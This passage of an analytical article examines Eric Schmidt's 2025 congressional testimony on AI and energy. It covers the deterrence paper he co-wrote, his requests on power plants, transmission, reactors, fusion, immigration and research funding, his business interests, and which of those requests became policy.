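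They were responding to a congressional commission that had proposed a government program to reach superintelligence first, modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. According to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025), they objected that the plan "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". They thought China might attack first, but they expected a standoff, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They predicted that if any country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would disable its program by cyberattack or sabotage, and that knowing this, no country would try. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*, summarized their alternative as deterrence, transparency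 and international cooperation.

Experts at RAND called the assumptions optimistic. They argued that cloud computing spreads the work over many sites, so there may be no single target to hit, and that even with nuclear weapons, countries struggled to discover how far along their rivals were. Schmidt's testimony partly answers the first point, since a 10 GW data center would be hard to hide or move. It does not answer the second, because satellite photos of a data center cannot show how capable the model inside has become.

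The paper can be reconciled with "get there first". The three men opposed a government bid for a monopoly but still wanted the United States to remain competitive. At the hearing Schmidt asked for power lines and faster permits for private companies, which is very different from asking for a secret crash program. A country that falls far behind also cannot deter anyone. The call for dialogue with China in his prepared statement fits this reading fairly well.

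Schmidt's spoken testimony is much harder to reconcile with the paper. The paper's central warning was that if the first country to reach superintelligence gains an advantage nobody can undo, its rivals have every reason to strike before it gets there. Schmidt told the committee about the lasting advantage, but neither he nor Wang mentioned the paper or the risk of a preemptive attack in their spoken testimony. In the paper, each side's ability to disable the other's data centers also keeps the peace. At the hearing, however, Wang told Richard Hudson, a North Carolina Republican, that the country must protect its grid from such attacks, and Schmidt had asked in writing for much more spending on that protection. Protecting the grid is sensible for many reasons, but it weakens the deterrent the paper relies on.

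### Schmidt's later views

By August 2025, Schmidt had moved somewhat from what he told Congress in April. That month he and Selina Xu, who researches China and AI at his family office, published an essay in the New York Times. They wrote that it was uncertain how soon anyone could achieve AGI, and that Silicon Valley's fixation on it risked letting China get ahead by putting existing AI to use. Schmidt still believed in a race with China, but where he had once feared that China would reach superintelligence first, he now worried that it would win while paying superintelligence much less attention.

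This better fits what happened with DeepSeek and its successors, which spread because they were cheap and free to download. It also weakens the argument for urgency. Countries can catch up in using a technology, as they have with most earlier ones, so a delay of several years in connecting data centers would set a country back, but it could recover.

Schmidt went further in a second essay with Xu, in 2026. Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026), a critical but sympathetic blog post, describes the essay as rather approving of Chinese restraint. China had stopped issuing new licenses for autonomous vehicles and banned AI companions for minors, and its courts had ruled that companies could not dismiss workers just to replace them with AI. At the hearing, Schmidt had complained that the Chinese government could "just decide" while American rules slowed everything down, but in these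 cases China was using that power to slow AI down.

He also said the government should treat AI as a public project, as it had treated space through NASA, and share some of the profits with citizens, perhaps through a national investment fund. In April 2025 he had told Latta that the private sector would create the new intelligence, and that the government's job was to understand it and help the industry succeed.

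## What Schmidt asked of Congress and how it was received

Schmidt mainly asked for power plants and transmission lines, but he also wanted changes to immigration, research funding, AI regulation and the organization of the White House. Several of these requests conflicted with the policies of the Trump administration, then in its third month.

### The requests

In his opening remarks, Schmidt named three needs: immigration of highly skilled people, "light touch regulation around cyber and bio threats", and, above all, energy. He said new transmission lines took 18 years on average and asked for federal ways to preempt the rules that delay them. Bhatia cited a line of about 300 miles between Oregon and Idaho that had spent nearly 20 years in planning without starting construction. A line that crosses several states needs permission from each, and a state has little reason to approve one that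 mostly benefits its neighbors. Federal preemption would solve that problem by reducing states' control over their own land.

New power plants also wait to connect to the grid, because the operator first has to study whether existing lines can carry their output. Balderson said that in some regions projects wait five years for the study alone. Schmidt called the delays "crazy", because the developers had the money and could build. A company can avoid the wait by putting a power plant next to its data center. Schmidt told Tonko this was ideal, but later told Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, that it was not particularly efficient.

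In his prepared statement, Schmidt listed five priorities for federal investment: the grid, a diverse energy supply with long-duration storage, cybersecurity for the energy sector, domestic manufacturing, and open-source AI. He wanted energy to become so abundant that it was "nearly free for our people". He also wanted the vice president to lead the proposed technology council, which would identify critical technologies, write national plans for them, and make federal agencies work together.

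Latta asked what a light touch meant. Schmidt said the government should find out, at a classified level, what China was doing, and have an agreement that kept it aware of what American companies were doing. These measures would inform the government but would not let it stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Turk's mandatory tests would have gone further, and he argued that the government had to take part because AI companies do not employ weapons experts. In writing, Schmidt allowed for regulation "focused on liability in extreme cases". He also told Raul Ruiz, a California Democrat, that Congress should raise the age threshold in the federal law on children's online privacy from 13 to 16.

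Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, was the last to question Schmidt. She ran out of time and asked him to send his suggestions for guardrails in writing, and he agreed. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce printed his written answers to members, starting on page 206 of the record.

### Gas, reactors and fusion

Schmidt's energy plan called for natural gas and renewables to meet demand now, small nuclear reactors to follow, and fusion to eventually replace gas.

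Republicans mostly asked about the first stage, and they wanted him to endorse gas, coal and "baseload" plants, which run around the clock. He agreed that the country needed more gas and more pipelines. When Julie Fedorchak of North Dakota asked whether the country should stop retiring plants that were still somewhat economic, he said yes. But when Joyce noted that Schmidt had once favored moving away from fossil fuels and suggested that renewables could not supply baseload power, Schmidt answered, "Not correct. I am sorry, sir." He said that renewables with batteries now cost roughly the same as new natural gas. He told Fedorchak that storage was largely solved, and that subsidies for renewables were fine as long as oil and gas had theirs.

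He was less clear about how much of the need renewables could meet. In the same exchange with Joyce, he said they might cover 25 or 30 percent, which is hard to reconcile with storage being largely solved. He may have meant the share the country could build in time.

The case for gas is weakest on construction time. Peters said an energy company had told him that a new gas plant took five years, largely because of a shortage of turbines, while solar took less than one. A gas plant ordered on the day of the hearing would therefore open in 2030, too late for the 29 GW that Schmidt expected data centers to need by 2027. Turk cited a federal forecast that renewables and storage would make up 93 percent of the capacity added in 2025. That share overstates how much electricity solar would supply, because solar produces nothing at night, but it shows what developers could build quickly. Schmidt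 conceded to Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, that the backlog would hurt American competitiveness.

Schmidt advised Evans to buy the solar panels that China was "allegedly dumping". He had told Palmer that the United States wanted full control of its supply chain, including energy, and had written that China's dominance in solar panels gave it leverage. Both positions are defensible, since a panel keeps working after a supplier cuts off deliveries, but he did not explain how he would reconcile them.

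Schmidt's position on coal disappointed Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican whose district includes Schmidt's hometown of Blacksburg. Griffith objected to closing a coal plant that had opened in 2012 because customers would pay for both the old plant and its replacement. Schmidt wanted to know why the plant was not running at full capacity, but he expected gas to replace coal in the long run because it is much cleaner.

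Palmer proposed putting small reactors on the sites of closed power plants, where the transmission lines still exist. Schmidt called small reactors "the correct path" and blamed regulation for the United States having none in use. He said that even a fast approval took 12 years and that regulators had set the radiation standard below natural background levels. His claim about radiation is roughly right, since the federal limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year on top of natural exposure, which averages about 3 millisieverts. Whether that limit is too strict depends on how harmful small doses are, which scientists still dispute.

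Fusion was the power source furthest from use. Schmidt told Robert Menendez, a New Jersey Democrat, that he expected several companies to demonstrate it by about 2030, but that abundant fusion power would not arrive until 2040 to 2045. He said a typical device would produce 400 MW, so it would take 240 of them to supply the 96 GW in his forecast.

### The climate argument

Schmidt had already made his case for building now and letting AI find cleaner energy later. In October 2024 he told a conference in Washington that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather rely on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back.

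The obvious objection is that Schmidt's proposal would certainly produce emissions, for the sake of discoveries that might never come. A modern gas plant emits about 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If gas alone supplied 96 GW all year, it would emit about 340 million tons, equal to 7 percent of current U.S. energy emissions. This is an upper limit, because Schmidt also wanted renewables. He offered no estimate of his own.

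Schmidt told Tonko that energy infrastructure lasts 40 years. By that figure, a gas plant that opens in 2030 would run until 2070, at least 25 years after he expected fusion to be abundant. If the owners closed it early, someone would have to absorb the kind of loss that Griffith complained about with coal. Otherwise, it would keep emitting after the cleaner source had arrived. A discovery also reduces emissions only once people build it at scale, which for fusion would take 10 to 15 years after a successful demonstration.

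Some evidence supports Schmidt. He told Fry that Google had used AI to improve the efficiency of its data centers by 15 percent, though its best engineers had designed them. AI could do similar work across the grid. But a saving of that size is small compared with the growth he was forecasting, and discovering new materials does not require every data center that companies want to build, since most will serve ordinary customers. Schmidt used the argument to justify all of this computing, but it is strongest for theportion used in energy research.

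Peters offered a more modest bargain. He would work with Republicans on natural gas if they agreed to regulate leaks of methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide. Schmidt took no position on the offer.

### Who pays

Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, entered into the record a study by Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School, who doubted utilities' claims that other customers don't pay data centers' costs. When a utility builds a substation or a power line, its regulator usually lets it recover the cost, plus a profit, from its customers. If the data center pays the whole cost, households are no worse off. Households pay more if the regulator spreads the cost over everyone, if a confidential contract gives the data center a discount, or if the utility builds for a data center that never opens.

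Ocasio-Cortez said some New York families were already paying $1,200 a month for energy while Congress was discussing huge investments in infrastructure that private companies would own. She asked Turk whether the cost of AI's growing energy use would end up on household bills, and he answered, "That is exactly right."

Turk, however, was describing the effect of repealing two tax credits for clean power, which he said would cost the average household $140 to $220 a year. In later answers he gave only the higher number. Neither figure measures how much data centers add to a bill.

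Balderson asked what technology companies should do to bring new generation online. Schmidt said that each state needed a strategy and added that Google had built its own substations in Ohio. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, asked whether keeping the tax credits was the best way to hold prices down. Schmidt replied, "I want more supply," and said Congress should encourage competition and not set prices. More supply lowers the price of electricity itself, but a bill also covers the wires, which are usually a monopoly, and competition between power plants does not determine who pays for them.

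### What Democrats drew out of him

Democrats used much of their time to attack the administration, and Schmidt often agreed with them. He told Ruiz that tariffs were tax increases that slow progress and lead to inflation. DeGette had already established that steel and aluminum for transmission lines would cost more.

Schmidt was harsher about cuts to research funding. The administration wanted to cap "indirect costs", the part of a grant that pays for laboratories, equipment and administration, at 15 percent of direct costs. A university with a negotiated rate of 50 percent receives $150,000 for a project with $100,000 of direct costs. Under the cap, it would receive $115,000. Schmidt told Trahan that the damage to American research would "harm the country for the next 50 years", and advised the government to target specific programs if it had a problem with them.

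Auchincloss pointed out that seven of the eight people who wrote the transformer paper were immigrants. He asked whether America could beat China in AI if President Trump's posture toward immigrants and universities persisted, and Schmidt said, "No." The commission he had chaired found that Chinese-born researchers had often contributed to the key papers in AI. He said that if those researchers went to China, leadership in the field would go with them. He told Landsman that China owed its lead in quantum technology to a physicist whom the United States had not allowed to stay.

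This was awkward for Republicans, who were using his account of the race to argue for more gas and fewer rules. Menendez accused them of staying silent while their own witnesses told them to reverse course. Guthrie answered that he had invited Schmidt to tell members what they needed to hear, even if it did not fit their ideology.

Few members questioned the race itself. The exception was Bentz, who supported it but asked what winning meant. He said the Manhattan Project's scientists had been trying to build a bomb, and he could not find an equally clear goal for AI. Wang listed uses in the economy, science and war. Schmidt gave his example of an Einstein on every phone and asked what would happen if that Einstein were Chinese. Bentz was asking because he wanted to persuade the public to set environmental rules aside. Without a clear goal, nobody can say how much power is enough or when the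 exemptions should end.

Praise came from both parties. Guthrie thanked Schmidt for a "sober assessment", Turk said he had described the stakes "incredibly eloquently", and McClellan called the hearing the most important of her two years in Congress.

### Press and critics

Before the hearing, Axios (2025) reported a growing bipartisan desire to help AI companies, and CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, welcomed the committee's interest in energy and computing. Coverage afterward mostly reported similar support. The Washington Post, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Industry Tells US Congress*, described the call for more energy as "a nearly unanimous sentiment". Members largely agreed that more energy was needed, but they disagreed sharply about its source and who should pay for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Schmidt Warns Congress* (2025) emphasized superintelligence and Schmidt's support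 for making chips in the United States.

Futurism was openly hostile. Besides repeating the mistaken 99 percent figure, it compared Schmidt's vision to "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 story by Harlan Ellison in which a superintelligence kills nearly all of humanity and torments the survivors. The comparison has some basis, since Ellison's machine grows out of computers that the United States, the Soviet Union and China built for use against one another. But Futurism mocked Schmidt more than it answered him. The Harvard study is a more serious challenge to his requests, although it came out before he testified and is about utilities.

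### Schmidt's financial interests

Schmidt, who disclosed at the hearing that he had invested in fusion, asked Congress to fund it. In writing, he asked the government to declare fusion a national priority, with "targeted investments". He told Menendez that cutting the national laboratories' fusion work would be "horrific", and that his own company hired its people from those laboratories.

Schmidt did not mention Relativity Space, a company that builds rockets in California. He had become its chief executive in March 2025, a month before the hearing. The space section of his prepared statement calls for "significant federal investment" in infrastructure and for policies that help commercial space companies. In May, he confirmed on X that he had bought Relativity to put data centers in orbit.

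Schmidt later went into data centers on the ground as well. In December 2025 Texas Pacific Land, a large landowner in West Texas, announced a $50 million investment in Bolt Data & Energy, which Schmidt co-founded and chairs, to develop data center campuses on Texas Pacific's land. Faster permits and grid connections would help such a business, so he stood to profit from much of what he requested. But he had been warning about competition with China for years before he founded Bolt, and his investment may well follow from that concern.

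### What became policy

Much of what Schmidt asked for on energy became policy within a year, though the administration favored some energy sources over others. Many others also asked for these changes, and the administration had begun some of them before he testified.

- **Tax credits.** The budget law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025 cut short the credits for wind and solar. Projects had to start construction within a year or enter service by the end of 2027. Nuclear, geothermal and storage kept their credits into the 2030s.
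- **Permits.** An executive order of July 2025 sped up federal permits for large data centers and for the gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants that supply them, but not for wind and solar. In December the House passed a broader permitting bill, the SPEED Act, and sent it to the Senate.
- **Reactors.** In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards, the two things Schmidt had complained about to Palmer.
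- **Grid connection.** In December 2025 federal regulators told PJM, the country's largest grid operator, to write rules for data centers that locate beside power plants.
- **Fusion.** The Department of Energy published a fusion roadmap and set up a dedicated office in the fall of 2025.

His requests on people and research fared worse. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main route for skilled foreign workers. The courts, not Congress, stopped the National Institutes of Health's 15 percent cap on indirect costs. The White House did not create the technology council in 2025.

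AI regulation stayed light. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to assess foreign models. Schmidt had described a similar role to Latta, but he wanted the work done at a classified level.

Wang asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, while Schmidt asked for preemption only to get transmission lines built. Five weeks after the hearing, the same committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of the budget bill. State attorneys general wrote to the Speaker about it. The House passed the moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.
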